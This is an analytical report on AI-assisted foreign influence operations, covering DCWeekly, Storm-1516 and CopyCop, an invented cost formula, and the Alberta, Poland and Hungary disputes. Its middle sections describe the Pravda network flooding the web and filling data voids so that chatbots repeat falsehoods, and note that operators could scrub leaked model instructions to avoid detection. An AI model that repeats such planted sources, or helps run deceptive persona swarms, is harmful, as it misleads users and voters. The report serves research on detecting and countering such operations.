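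About 63 percent of participants had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which would mean some 32 million Americans, but 1 percent of participants accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and at least half of the feeds contained none in a typical week. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably favoured Donald Trump already, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

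The researchers then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions on eight election issues, how far apart the two candidates seemed, or votes. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

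These results rule out large effects more firmly than small ones. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion, the researchers could exclude a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers. A field experiment they cite found that targeted issue advertising moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small an effect for their own study to have detected.

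The study also offers little evidence on what heavy exposure would do to undecided voters, because exposure was concentrated among one percent of the 1,496 people studied, or about 15 people. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read, and they did not assign the posts at random. They studied only Twitter, so they could not assess the agency's work on Facebook or the effect of hacked documents. They suggest that Russia may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that its campaign had succeeded.

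### DCWeekly before and after a language model

DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, offers a rare chance to compare a site's output before and after its operators adopted a language model. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After that date, it used a model to reword stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media, while keeping the same facts and photographs.

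*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before the drop for comparison, which makes the estimate more cautious.

The range of topics also seems to have widened. A standard measure of how evenly an article's content is spread across topics rose from an average of 0.29 to 0.45, though this is only indirect evidence that the whole site covered more subjects, because it measures the mix within each article. The site's sources provide better evidence. Its operators had relied on a few outlets that already had the slant they wanted, whereas a model could add that slant to a mainstream story. Coverage of guns and crime increased even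 after the researchers allowed for articles about Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible with either set.

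The model let the operators hide where a story came from and choose its slant. The comparison does not show that it replaced paid propagandists at lower cost, because the older articles were copied from other people's journalism at almost no cost. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, and they had no figures for the site's real readership.

They suspect that most of the articles were there to make the site look genuine. Its operators also used it to launder more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress. The rewritten news may have made the yacht story more credible, but it spread because somebody had invented a scandal that people wanted to share.

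### Storm-1516 and the CopyCop sites

Researchers at Clemson University, who helped expose DCWeekly, were also the first to spot the campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516 in 2024. Its operators invent a scandal, often with a forged document or an AI-generated witness, and place it on a fake news site. Anonymous accounts and friendly influencers then spread it. Many of these stories appear on a network of sites known as CopyCop. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, documented 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025.

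The operation has shifted its focus from the United States to European countries that fund Ukraine's defence. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) analysed the false claims recorded by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They counted 11 claims about the United States in 2024 and one in 2025, after American aid had almost stopped. Claims about France and Germany rose from 12 in 2024 to 30 in 2025.

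Most of these stories were personal smears that did not exploit a real grievance. They alleged, for example, that President Emmanuel Macron had a lower IQ than a gorilla, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had injured an airport worker while piloting his plane and paid for the man's silence. But a French official told NewsGuard that the operation also takes up current disputes such as the farmers' protests. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a more direct attack on alliance cohesion. In July and August 2026, accounts linked to the operation spread four false stories to weaken foreign confidence that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could defend themselves and support Ukraine. In the worked example of an alliance under strain, such stories would target trust between allies and would not depend on protests in the Baltic states.

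Government decisions have mostly gone against the operation's aims. The story about Merz appeared two days before the German parliament passed a budget that raised aid to Ukraine by 3 billion euros, to 11.5 billion for 2026. European military aid in 2025 was 67 percent higher than the previous three years' average, though it might have risen further without the stories. American aid did collapse, but this followed a change of president, and the operation's earlier stories about Ukrainian corruption were one small influence among many.

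In November 2026, hackers published messages from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that an associate whom earlier reporting linked to the GRU, Russian military intelligence, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. The money came from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Dougan has denied any link to the Russian government.

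European officials and journalists have treated Dougan as a central figure, and the EU sanctioned him in December 2025. But Lyndell (*Johnny on the spot*, 2026) concludes from the same messages that Dougan received "virtually no money" for his work. By 2026 he was complaining about how little he earned and threatening to leave for Belarus. The operation kept growing, so it probably no longer depended on him, if it ever had.

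### How researchers recognise machine-written articles

The strongest evidence that a model wrote an article is part of the model's instructions left in the published text. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) covers 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and documents such leaks on 50 of the sites. Some articles ended with a model-generated note about the source text. Others contained stray English or claimed to be the work of an expert with decades of experience. One included a complete model-generated checklist of how it had followed ten instructions, including to condemn Macron and Zelensky, speak well of Vladimir Putin and leave out mention of other media.

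The researchers found leaks in 238 articles, or about 9 percent of the collection. That number is approximate because they used another language model to find the leaks and did not check its accuracy against human readers. An article without a leak could still be machine-written, since a careful editor would have deleted any leaks.

Repeated text is weaker evidence of AI use, because people can recycle text without AI, as DCWeekly's operators did before they had a model. Nearly 10 percent of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent in a collection from mainstream French newspapers. This repetition supports the case for AI mainly because it appears alongside leaked instructions to extract and rewrite existing articles.

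A third method is meant to identify the model. Language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than human text. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, had concluded that CopyCop's operators ran uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on their own machines. Icard and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite the French articles and the newspaper articles. The three Llama models under suspicion changed the French articles less than the newspaper articles, as expected. But so did two Mistral models, which nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the largest difference. The result is therefore consistent with Recorded Future's conclusion but does not confirm it.

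If the operators did run their own model, the leaks are the closest outsiders can get to seeing the instructions. The operators could remove the leaks by checking their articles before publication.

The propaganda articles were also poor journalism. They were vaguer and more negative than the newspaper articles and contained about a third as many quotations. One propaganda article accused Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by neglecting thefts of expensive bicycles. The researchers cannot say how much of this came from the model rather than the propagandists, but the checklist suggests that some of it was deliberate.

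### What 274 million views measure

NewsGuard reported 274 million views on X for 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026. Its subheading described these views as "hundreds of millions of viewers", although France and Germany have only about 150 million inhabitants between them. One person who sees ten posts adds ten views, so the total doesn't show how many people saw the claims.

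The figures for 2016 show how large this gap can be. Twitter counted 288 million views of Russian posts in the ten or eleven weeks around the election, a total similar to NewsGuard's. Eady and colleagues treat that figure as an extreme upper limit on the number of people exposed. They found that a small minority of users had received most of the posts, and they found no measurable change in opinion. Storm-1516's audience may be less concentrated, but a view total doesn't show how the views were distributed, how many of the viewers could vote in France or Germany, how many were automated accounts, or how many believed what they saw.

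View totals are more useful for comparing stories, because the same platform counts views in much the same way for each one. An invented story linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein appeared in 38,000 posts on X and drew 20.4 million views. In its first four days, the story about Merz and the airport worker drew 7.8 million views on X and Telegram from only 1,410 posts. The Macron story had 27 times as many posts but fewer than three times as many views.

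A few posts can account for much of a fake story's total views. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* describes a fake video about Zelensky's former chief of staff that drew 4 million views across 4,300 posts. A single post by a pro-Kremlin account drew 1.8 million of those views within a day.

Counting an operation's output can be just as misleading. Matryoshka, another Russian operation, makes fake news videos in the style of the BBC and other broadcasters. It published 57 videos about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, more than the 45 it published in all of 2025. According to Huet and colleagues, these videos typically spread far less than Storm-1516's stories.

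NewsGuard counts only claims it has found and debunked, and it is more likely to notice a story that has already spread. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded over 1,000 AI-generated videos for the operation in the first three months of 2026. NewsGuard had identified four new claims about France and Germany by late February. Microsoft counted videos and NewsGuard counted claims, and the counts cover different countries, but they suggest that many of the videos either repeated the same few stories or failed to spread.

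### The cost of a usable post

A simple formula shows how much a language model can save. Let *g* be the cost of generating a draft, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *u* the share of drafts that are good enough to publish. Then

cost per usable post = (*g* + *r*) / *u*.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose writers and reviewers earn $10 an hour. A writer needs half an hour to draft a short article, a reviewer needs three minutes to check it, and 90 percent of the drafts are usable. A model produces a draft for one cent and the review still takes three minutes, but only 60 percent of the drafts are usable.

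| Method | Generation | Review | Usable share | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | $5.00 | $0.50 | 90% | $6.11 |
| Model, with review | $0.01 | $0.50 | 60% | $0.85 |
| Free model, with review | $0.00 | $0.50 | 60% | $0.83 |
| Model, without review | $0.01 | $0.00 | 60% | $0.02 |

The language model cuts the cost of a usable post to about a seventh. Nearly all the remaining cost is human review, so even if generating the text were free, operators would save only two cents more per post. A better model would help mainly by producing fewer bad drafts. Operators can also skip the review, but then they publish the bad drafts along with the good ones. The instructions left on the French sites suggest that CopyCop's operators often skipped it.

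Cheaper posts do not make views much cheaper. Suppose an influencer charges $500 to promote a story and brings it 100,000 views. If a person writes the story for $6.11, the total is $506.11, or $5.06 per thousand views. A model writes it for $0.85, about a seventh as much, but this lowers the total by only 1 percent, to $500.85, or $5.01 per thousand views.

Spending the savings on more posts may add little reach if those posts don't find new readers. If a network has 200 real followers and each looks at five of its posts a day, it can get at most 1,000 views a day from them, whether it publishes 50 posts or 350. CopyCop seems to have met a limit of this kind in 2024. Its operators registered 120 new websites in three days that May, but Recorded Future (2024) found that by early June their new AI-generated content had received "little to no amplification" on social media. A year later the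 company reported high engagement with the network's targeted stories, which influencers had promoted. The Rybar posts that OpenAI traced to a single prompt fit the same pattern.

Writing may not have been the main expense even before AI. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about 2.5 per person. The count may leave out a lot of minor activity, but a full-time writer could easily produce more than 2.5 items a week, so much of the payroll probably went on other work, such as running accounts and building an audience.

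Cheap text is most valuable where it doesn't need to attract readers. It can fill out a fake news site so that a visitor who follows a link to one invented story sees what looks like a real newspaper. It can also supply pages to search engines and chatbots, which collect text whether or not anyone has read it.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network, which is separate from the old Soviet newspaper, publishes on a scale that makes little sense if its intended readers are human. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network began in April 2022 and grew to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They carried more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

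NewsGuard believes the network is meant to influence chatbots and calls the tactic "AI grooming". In an audit published in March 2025, it tested the chatbots of ten leading AI companies on false stories the network had spread. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 34 percent of their answers, debunked them in 48 percent and gave no real answer in 18 percent. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles.

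NewsGuard asked only about known falsehoods, so its figure of a third does not measure how much of what chatbots tell people about Russia is propaganda. The audit also does not show that the network has changed how the models were trained, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that cites a Pravda article probably found it in a search. The audit is well over a year old, and chatbots have changed a great deal since.

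Other researchers blame the errors on data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages address. Storm-1516 staged a video in which supposed Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Trump. Four leading chatbots repeated the story as fact and cited the Pravda network. Newspapers seldom report that an event did not happen, so for a while almost every page about the burning claimed it was real. When reliable pages are this scarce, a handful of false ones could mislead a chatbot as easily as millions.

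The two explanations lead to different predictions. If flooding the web works, a chatbot's errors should increase with the number of copies, even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If data voids cause the errors, they should cluster on obscure questions and become rarer once a credible outlet publishes a correction. An average error rate over a set of chosen falsehoods cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The data void explanation needs fewer assumptions and fits the citations at least as well. The network may still be responsible under that explanation, since an operator can deliberately fill a void that nobody else has noticed.

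Data voids could matter for wedge issues, because an obscure treaty or a provincial dispute may have little reliable coverage in any language. But a chatbot's false answer reaches only the person who asked, and NewsGuard's audit did not measure how many people ask about such subjects or test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

### Swarms and simulated audiences

In 2025 and 2026 researchers warned that operators could automate the accounts as well as the text. In an AI "swarm", many AI agents would each run a separate false identity and reply to real people, while sharing information and coordinating changes to their messages. A related idea is the simulated audience, in which language models imitate members of a target group so that an operator can test a message before posting it.

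A swarm of agents might reduce costs other than writing, since it could do much of the work that seems to have occupied the Internet Research Agency's 400 staff. It might also reach people despite having few followers. By election day in 2016, 75 to 80 percent of exposures to foreign campaigns' posts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people already followed. Agents that won the trust of a few well-connected people could have their posts shared in the same way.

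An experiment on a simulated platform can show that AI agents are able to coordinate, but not that their accounts would escape detection on X or that real people would follow them. When the simulated users are also language models, their opinions may shift more easily than those of people with jobs, friends and long-held loyalties.

The automation that investigators have observed is simpler. CopyCop used a checklist to have a model rewrite one article at a time. On DCWeekly, a model scored stories for importance without imitating readers, and the operators probably used the scores to choose what to publish. Anthropic has disclosed the nearest known cases to a swarm, including the commercial service that ran political personas with Claude and the Iranian opposition network that used Claude to impersonate an activist in live conversations. In both cases, people set the goals and chose the targets.

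The lack of publicly documented swarms is weak evidence that none exist, because a good swarm would look like a crowd of unconnected people and might run on open-weight models. But agents that share a model and instructions may reveal their connection by repeating the same phrases or making the same mistakes, as the French websites did.

Simulated audiences are harder to detect because testing a message on them leaves no trace on a platform. They would automate the first step of reflexive control, building a model of the target, and would be useful only if that model were accurate. A language model's training data may include what people in a region have written online but little about those who rarely post. To find out whether the simulation was wrong about them, the operator would have to compare its answers with those of real residents.

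## Three local disputes under outside pressure: Alberta, Poland and Hungary

Researchers can usually measure a propaganda network only by how much it publishes and how many views it gets. In Alberta, an oil-rich province of western Canada, they tracked outside material about a single dispute for more than a year before residents voted on it. Poland and Hungary offer shorter comparisons. The Polish case involves a single anonymous account, while in Hungary the governing party produced much of the AI content itself.

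### Alberta's grievances and the road to a vote

Many Albertans believe their province pays more into Canada than it gets back, and that the federal government has held back its energy industry with regulation and poor access to markets. Kolga, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and National Unity Under Threat*, trace the current separatist movement to the 2015 fall in oil prices, which hit the province hard. This resentment had rarely turned into votes for independence. According to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), former premier Jason Kenney recalled that separatist parties used to get 1 or 2 percent of the vote, and said anger over COVID-19 restrictions mobilised many of the activists who later joined the movement.

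Elections Alberta approved a petition for a referendum on 2 January 2026. Its announcement, *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced*, gives the proposed question, which asked whether Alberta should "cease to be a part of Canada" and become an independent state. The organisers needed about 178,000 signatures by May. The provincial legislature had recently made such petitions easier by requiring fewer signatures, allowing more time to collect them and dropping a ban on unconstitutional proposals.

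On 13 May a court struck down the petition because nobody had properly consulted Indigenous peoples, even though separation would affect their treaty rights. Officials still checked the signatures, in case an appeal succeeded, and verified almost 223,000. A rival petition for staying in Canada had more than 400,000 signatures.

Premier Danielle Smith opposed independence but was under pressure from separatists in her own United Conservative Party. On 21 May she announced that a vote would go ahead anyway, with a different question. Voters would choose whether Alberta should remain a province of Canada or its government should begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. Elections Alberta listed the question as the last of ten on the October ballot and its result as non-binding. In a survey that month, Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* found that 51 percent of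 Albertans thought the question confusing.

### Russian websites and American supporters

Kolga founded DisinfoWatch, a Canadian group that tracks foreign disinformation, and wrote the May 2026 report with researchers from two companies that build AI tools for analysts. They say that foreigners did not create the movement, but they are concerned that Russia, the United States and people looking for profit were exploiting it.

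Their best evidence of a covert Russian effort is a pair of websites that Recorded Future had tied to Storm-1516 in 2025. One posed as an Alberta separatist site and had matching TikTok and YouTube accounts. An article on it claimed that Ottawa takes $20,000 a year from every Albertan family. The figure came from a real University of Calgary paper, but it was based on a historical average ending in 2018, not an annual bill. As with the Okinawan protest, the operators distorted something true. Kolga and colleagues acknowledge that the websites and accounts appear to have drawn limited engagement.

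They also counted articles in the Canadian section of the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media. Between 24 December 2025 and 25 April 2026, 67 articles were about "Alberta", "Albertans" or the "51st state", compared with 14 about Ontario. The comparison is uneven because "51st state" is President Trump's phrase for annexing all of Canada, and the Ontario count had no such extra search term. The count is also tiny for this network, which published nearly 10,000 articles a day across all its sites in 2024. At that rate, it would publish 67 in about ten minutes.

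The report calls the Russian operation "escalating", but its four months of data do not show a rising trend. Mentions of Alberta were concentrated near the start, in January 2026, when news broke of contacts between American officials and Alberta separatists, so the network seems to have followed the news.

Americans were far more visible and mostly acted in the open. Separatist leaders said senior US officials had met them at least three times since Trump returned to office. One leader claimed to have met people at the top of the State Department who were "enthusiastic" about independence. The Trump administration replied that it regularly meets civil society groups and that the meetings did not signal support. On 22 January the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Alberta "a natural partner for the US" in an interview. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told his audience that Washington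 should recognise an independent Alberta and put it on the way to statehood. A clip of his remarks drew about 171,000 views on X.

Kolga and colleagues see Russian and American efforts converging in Tenet Media, a company that American prosecutors say received almost $10 million in covert Russian funding. Two of its best-known commentators, Benny Johnson and Tim Pool, later welcomed the idea of Alberta leaving Canada. But the Alberta videos that the report cites date from January 2026, more than a year after prosecutors exposed the funding in September 2024. The earlier payments are a reason to look closely at both men's work, but they do not show that Russia paid for or requested these videos.

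### Twenty YouTube channels

The outside material with the largest audience came from YouTube channels that posed as Albertan or Canadian commentators, rather than from either government. *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) identified 20 of these channels, which had drawn nearly 40 million views in a year. The researchers, from a Canadian group that studies online politics called the Media Ecosystem Observatory, began with a known channel, Canadian Reporter, and searched YouTube for its video titles. They found over 1,000 other channels, 35 of which used almost identical titles. They then removed those that might be genuine or were not mainly about Alberta, which left 20.

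Some of the channels used AI voices or AI-generated presenters, while five showed real people reading scripts. One reader, apparently unfamiliar with Alberta, called the Alberta Prosperity Project, a separatist group, the "Atlanta prosperity project". Another voice read the stage direction "cough" aloud. A narrator who claimed to have talked to people in three towns in British Columbia was an actor in Pennsylvania. Ross and colleagues suspect that the channels hired actors after YouTube tightened its rules on inauthentic content in July 2025. If so, AI had made the videos cheap to produce, but the operators had to pay people to keep them online.

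The team transcribed 4,474 videos and had a language model classify them minute by minute. In the fake channels' videos that mentioned Alberta, 65 percent of segments portrayed the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40 percent on six genuine separatist channels. About 7 percent favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6 percent on the genuine channels. The most-watched video, with 710,000 views, claimed that 65 percent of Albertans openly supported separation or US statehood, though no published poll had found anything close to that.

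In April the researchers could not tell who ran the channels. They flagged a potential covert influence operation and thought the emphasis on annexation made a political motive plausible. Two days later CBC News linked some of the channels to video producers in the Netherlands. By September YouTube had removed the channels, and the same researchers were describing the network as a business in *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026).

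This case shows how hard it is to tell a foreign state from a foreign business by looking at the content, and it took following the money to settle the question. The false identities, shared scripts and near-identical titles were good evidence that the channels were connected, but both a propaganda agency and a company selling advertising space can work that way. Even the enthusiasm for annexation has a commercial explanation, because outrage attracts viewers. Ross and colleagues found that Canadian accounts posting about Alberta's independence received 1.7 times as much engagement as other Canadian accounts posting about other political topics.

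No one outside YouTube knows how many Albertans were watching. Forty million views would be almost 13 for every registered voter in the province if all the viewers had lived there. Most of the 491 commenters who mentioned a location named somewhere in the United States, but they are a very small and unreliable sample, less than 1 percent of all commenters. Some commenting also looked coordinated, with the same accounts appearing on as many as 13 channels within minutes of an upload. An American audience would have been just as profitable for the channels but could not have voted in Alberta.

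### Two research teams, two conclusions

In May, Kolga's team concluded that Russia was running a deliberate operation and that American involvement was growing. In September, the Media Ecosystem Observatory reported "no evidence of a covert, coordinated or disproportionate campaign" by either country to influence opinion on secession online. It did document open American engagement, which rose sharply in late August during a trade war between the United States and Canada.

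Chris Ross and Aengus Bridgman, who co-wrote the September report, had also helped Kolga's team analyse its survey, and both teams used the same sample of 1,479 Canadians. The conflict between the two reports therefore comes mainly from the other evidence each team used and from what each counted as interference. Only 186 of the respondents lived in Alberta, a small sample for the May report's claims about which Albertans were vulnerable to manipulation.

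Kolga and colleagues started from suspected sources, examining what Russian sites, American officials and influencers were publishing about Alberta. This is a good way to find an operation that few people have noticed, but it cannot show how much of the debate the operation accounts for. Ross and colleagues instead measured engagement with the debate on five platforms from January 2025, and found that just 114 accounts had received about half of it. Sixty-six of these accounts favoured independence, 29 favoured remaining in Canada and the others took no side. This method gives almost no weight to a website with hardly any readers.

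Their definitions differ as well. The May report treats Treasury Secretary Bessent's interview, a podcast and a forged identity as parts of one threat. It rates Bessent's remark Category 5 on an adapted Breakout Scale because of his office, although a cabinet minister has a national audience from the start. Most of the American activity was open, so it would not count as an influence operation under the narrower definition, however unwelcome Canadians found it.

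The studies' dates explain less of the difference. The September study covered the months that Kolga's team had examined and several more, so it should have picked up a large Russian campaign on the main platforms, though it might have missed a small one. The Pravda sites are outside social media, and a foreign operator who convincingly posed as an Albertan could have been counted as one.

A third set of findings came from Brian McQuinn, one of Kolga's co-authors, who runs Cipher AI, the company whose software the May report used. In *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says*, Kanygin (2026) reports that McQuinn's team scanned thousands of websites and social media for July and August and attributed the vast majority of influence attempts to Russian-linked participants. In October the team put the Russian share at 76 percent, down from 80, with the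 rest American. But these are shares of what the team classed as suspected foreign activity, so they don't show how much of the overall debate that activity made up.

Premier Smith said that the police and the intelligence service had briefed her, that nothing had reached the level of criminal involvement, and that bot farms that might be linked to Russia appeared to be amplifying posts. Her source for the bot farms was "a group called Cipher", the same research behind McQuinn's account, so her statement does not independently confirm a Russian role in them.

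The two reports can both be largely right. Russian operators published material about Alberta, some of it under false identities, and there is little sign that many Albertans saw it. The September finding is the better guide to the scale of the problem because it reports a proportion. It is weaker on activity away from public platforms. On 3 October The Globe and Mail reported that political operatives tied to the Republican Party were assisting the separatist campaign, and a study of posts would be unlikely to detect such help.

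Most of the AI content that the September study measured came from participants in the debate. The share of pro-independence posts on X with AI-generated images had risen 3.5-fold since January 2025, and such images made up nearly a third of all images in some Facebook groups. Ross and colleagues also say that people often accuse the genuine movement of being a foreign creation, which they call "unfortunate and undeserved". When a separatist illustrates a post using a cheap AI tool, the image doesn't show where the opinion came from.

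### What Albertans decided

On 19 October 2026, about 1.56 million people (74.9 percent of those who cast a valid vote) chose to remain a province of Canada, and 520,000 (25.1 percent) chose to start the process towards a binding referendum. Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026) puts turnout on the question at 70.4 percent, which *Final numbers in* (Farrell, 2026) describes as the highest for any provincewide vote since at least 1975. The process towards separation won a majority in only two electoral districts, both rural, and by less than two percentage points in each.

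Polls had barely moved in the previous five months. Results differed far more between pollsters than between any one pollster's successive polls, so following each pollster separately is safest.

| Pollster | Chose the referendum process, May to early July | August to September | Last October poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| Leger | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Ipsos | 19% | 20% | 23% |
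| Pollara | 23% | No poll | 23% |
| Abacus Data | No poll | 24% | 24% |
| Research Co. | No poll | 22% | 22% |

In late May, Angus Reid found 35 percent in favour of the process and Ipsos found 19 percent, within about a week of each other. Anyone who read the two polls as a trend would have wrongly concluded that support had collapsed. Angus Reid Institute (2026) reported in August that support for separation, on the simpler question of whether to leave or stay, had not changed significantly since May, when it was 30 percent.

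Support for separation had risen over the longer term. Kolga and colleagues cite an April poll that put it at 27 percent, the highest in five years. They warned that support for independence had surged late in Quebec in 1995 and in Scotland in 2014, but there was no late surge in Alberta. In the August survey, only about 16 percent of Albertans under 35 wanted to start the process, compared with 48 percent of men aged 55 and over, so their concern about young people also looks misplaced for this vote. They had identified younger Canadians as the most susceptible to foreign-amplified content because this group was more tolerant of American politicians backing separatists.

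The vote also showed how poorly online engagement reflects public opinion. Among the most influential accounts, those for independence had outperformed those against it by about eight to one, but the independence side lost the vote by three to one. A minister or foreign embassy that judged the province by its social media would have been badly misled. Under reflexive control theory, an operator would exploit this kind of error.

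Foreign content cannot plausibly have decided the result, because about 518,000 voters would have had to switch sides to reverse it. It could more easily have affected whether the vote happened, since the independence petition cleared its threshold by only about 45,000 signatures. Even that link is uncertain, because the court struck the petition down and Smith was responding to members of her own party when she called the vote.

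Afterwards Smith promised not to hold a second referendum and told separatists in her party to join a different one. Keith Wilson, a separatist leader, argued that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province should be treated better. ABC News reports that Trump's trade war and annexation threats helped the prime minister, Mark Carney, rally support in a province where his Liberal Party has long been unpopular. This is consistent with Crawford's theory, since threats can unite people, but another operator could still exploit the grievance Wilson described.

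### Polish videos calling for an EU exit

In December 2025 a TikTok account called Prawilne Polki, roughly "Proper Polish Women", began posting AI-generated videos in which young women, some in the national colours, called for Poland to leave the European Union. The videos drew about 200,000 views in two weeks. Even if each view came from a different person in Poland, the videos would have reached only about 0.5% of the population.

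Although the women did not exist, some Poles had real objections to the EU. Farmers had protested against its climate rules and against imports of Ukrainian grain, and many voters disliked its migration policy. Only a minority wanted to leave, but some supported it openly, including Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician who had won about 6 percent of the vote in that year's presidential election.

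The government's spokesman, Adam Szłapka, said the videos were undoubtedly Russian disinformation and pointed to Russian syntax in what the women said. Language can be a useful clue, as the untranslated *svetofor* on the Burke Institute's website was, but it can only suggest who wrote or translated a script and cannot show who paid for it. The government did not publish technical evidence, such as payment records or login data, that would tie the account to a Russian agency.

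The Dutch channels show why this matters. The Polish account had previously carried English-language entertainment under another name, and Ross and colleagues report that inauthentic operations often buy and rebrand old accounts, whatever their purpose. Whoever ran it may have wanted only an audience and found that EU exit attracted one. Russia had an obvious motive and a long record of similar work, so the government's suspicion was reasonable, but "undoubtedly" was too strong for the evidence it had made public.

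The account disappeared from TikTok at the end of December. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, asked the European Commission to investigate whether TikTok had met its duties under EU platform law. The request and the news coverage probably brought the videos to many more people than the account had, but those people also learned that the women were fake.

### AI content in Hungary's election

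Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is harder to describe as a foreign operation, because the best-documented AI content came from the governing side. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010. His main opponent was Péter Magyar, a former insider who led a new party, Tisza.

In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's political director (no relation), shared an AI-made video in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. In February 2026 the prime minister's party, Fidesz, published an AI-generated film of a small girl waiting for her father while soldiers executed him in a war. The message was that Magyar and his allies in Brussels would drag Hungary into the fighting in Ukraine.

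These themes were also wedge issues between Hungary and its allies. Orbán's government had repeatedly obstructed EU support for Ukraine, and the EU had withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. Moscow would gain from inflaming both disputes, but Fidesz had its own electoral reasons to do so and a much larger audience than any anonymous account. When a party and a foreign state want voters to hear the same message, researchers cannot tell from the content alone whether one is following the other.

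There was some evidence of a separate Russian effort. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions, had a plan to support Orbán with posts written in Russia and published by Hungarian influencers. The plan is evidence of the firm's intent, but investigators would need the published posts and proof of who supplied them to establish how much of it the firm carried out. Trump had also publicly endorsed Orbán.

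Tisza won a two-thirds majority, and Orbán conceded on election night. AI content, state resources and foreign sympathy together were not enough to keep him in power. The effect of the videos is unclear from the result, because voters were also judging sixteen years of his government, including a weak economy and corruption scandals. He might have lost by more without the videos, or the execution film may have cost him votes because some people found it distasteful.

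### Comparing the three disputes

| | Alberta | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the grievance | Old and widely felt, though most people opposed separation | Real complaints about EU policy, with exit a minority cause | Real disputes over Ukraine and EU money, central to the government's campaign |
| Who spread the material | Mostly local activists and influencers; also American public figures, a Dutch business and Russian sites | One anonymous account | The governing party; a Russian firm planned to help |
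| Attribution | Clear for open American support, good for the Dutch business, reasonable for the Russian sites | A government judgement, with language as the public evidence | Certain for the party's own videos; a reported plan for the Russian firm |
| Reach | Nearly 40 million YouTube views, location unknown; little engagement with the Russian sites | About 200,000 views | A national campaign, with no reliable total for foreign content |
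| Result | 75 percent voted to remain | Account removed, no move towards leaving the EU | The government lost |

A covert foreign operator would have been competing with Alberta's separatists, Polish opponents of the EU and Hungary's governing party, who already had audiences and spoke in their own names. They did not need a foreign state to supply their arguments, but AI made the groups easy to imitate. The imitations with the highest measured view counts belonged to a business that wanted viewers and had no evident stake in how they voted.

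The label matters because each kind of source calls for a different response. A government can expel a foreign agent or protest to an ally, and a platform can stop paying a channel that lies about who runs it. A citizen with an AI-generated poster has usually done nothing to warrant action by either. The Alberta researchers needed months and the help of journalists to classify one network correctly, and by then it had received most of its views.

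The failure of all three causes does not show that such material is ineffective, because the cases have no comparison group. Nobody can observe an Alberta with the same grievances, premier and American president but no foreign content. One percentage point of the valid vote was about 20,800 people. If outside material had moved that many, in either direction, the polls could not have detected it, because their margins of error were around three points.

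## What controlled experiments show about AI persuasion

An experiment can supply the comparison group that Alberta lacked. Researchers ask volunteers for their opinion on an issue, then have a computer randomly choose who gets a persuasive message. The rest, the control group, get no message or a harmless one. Because the groups differ only by chance, any later difference in their opinions comes from either the message or luck, and luck becomes a less likely explanation as the sample grows.

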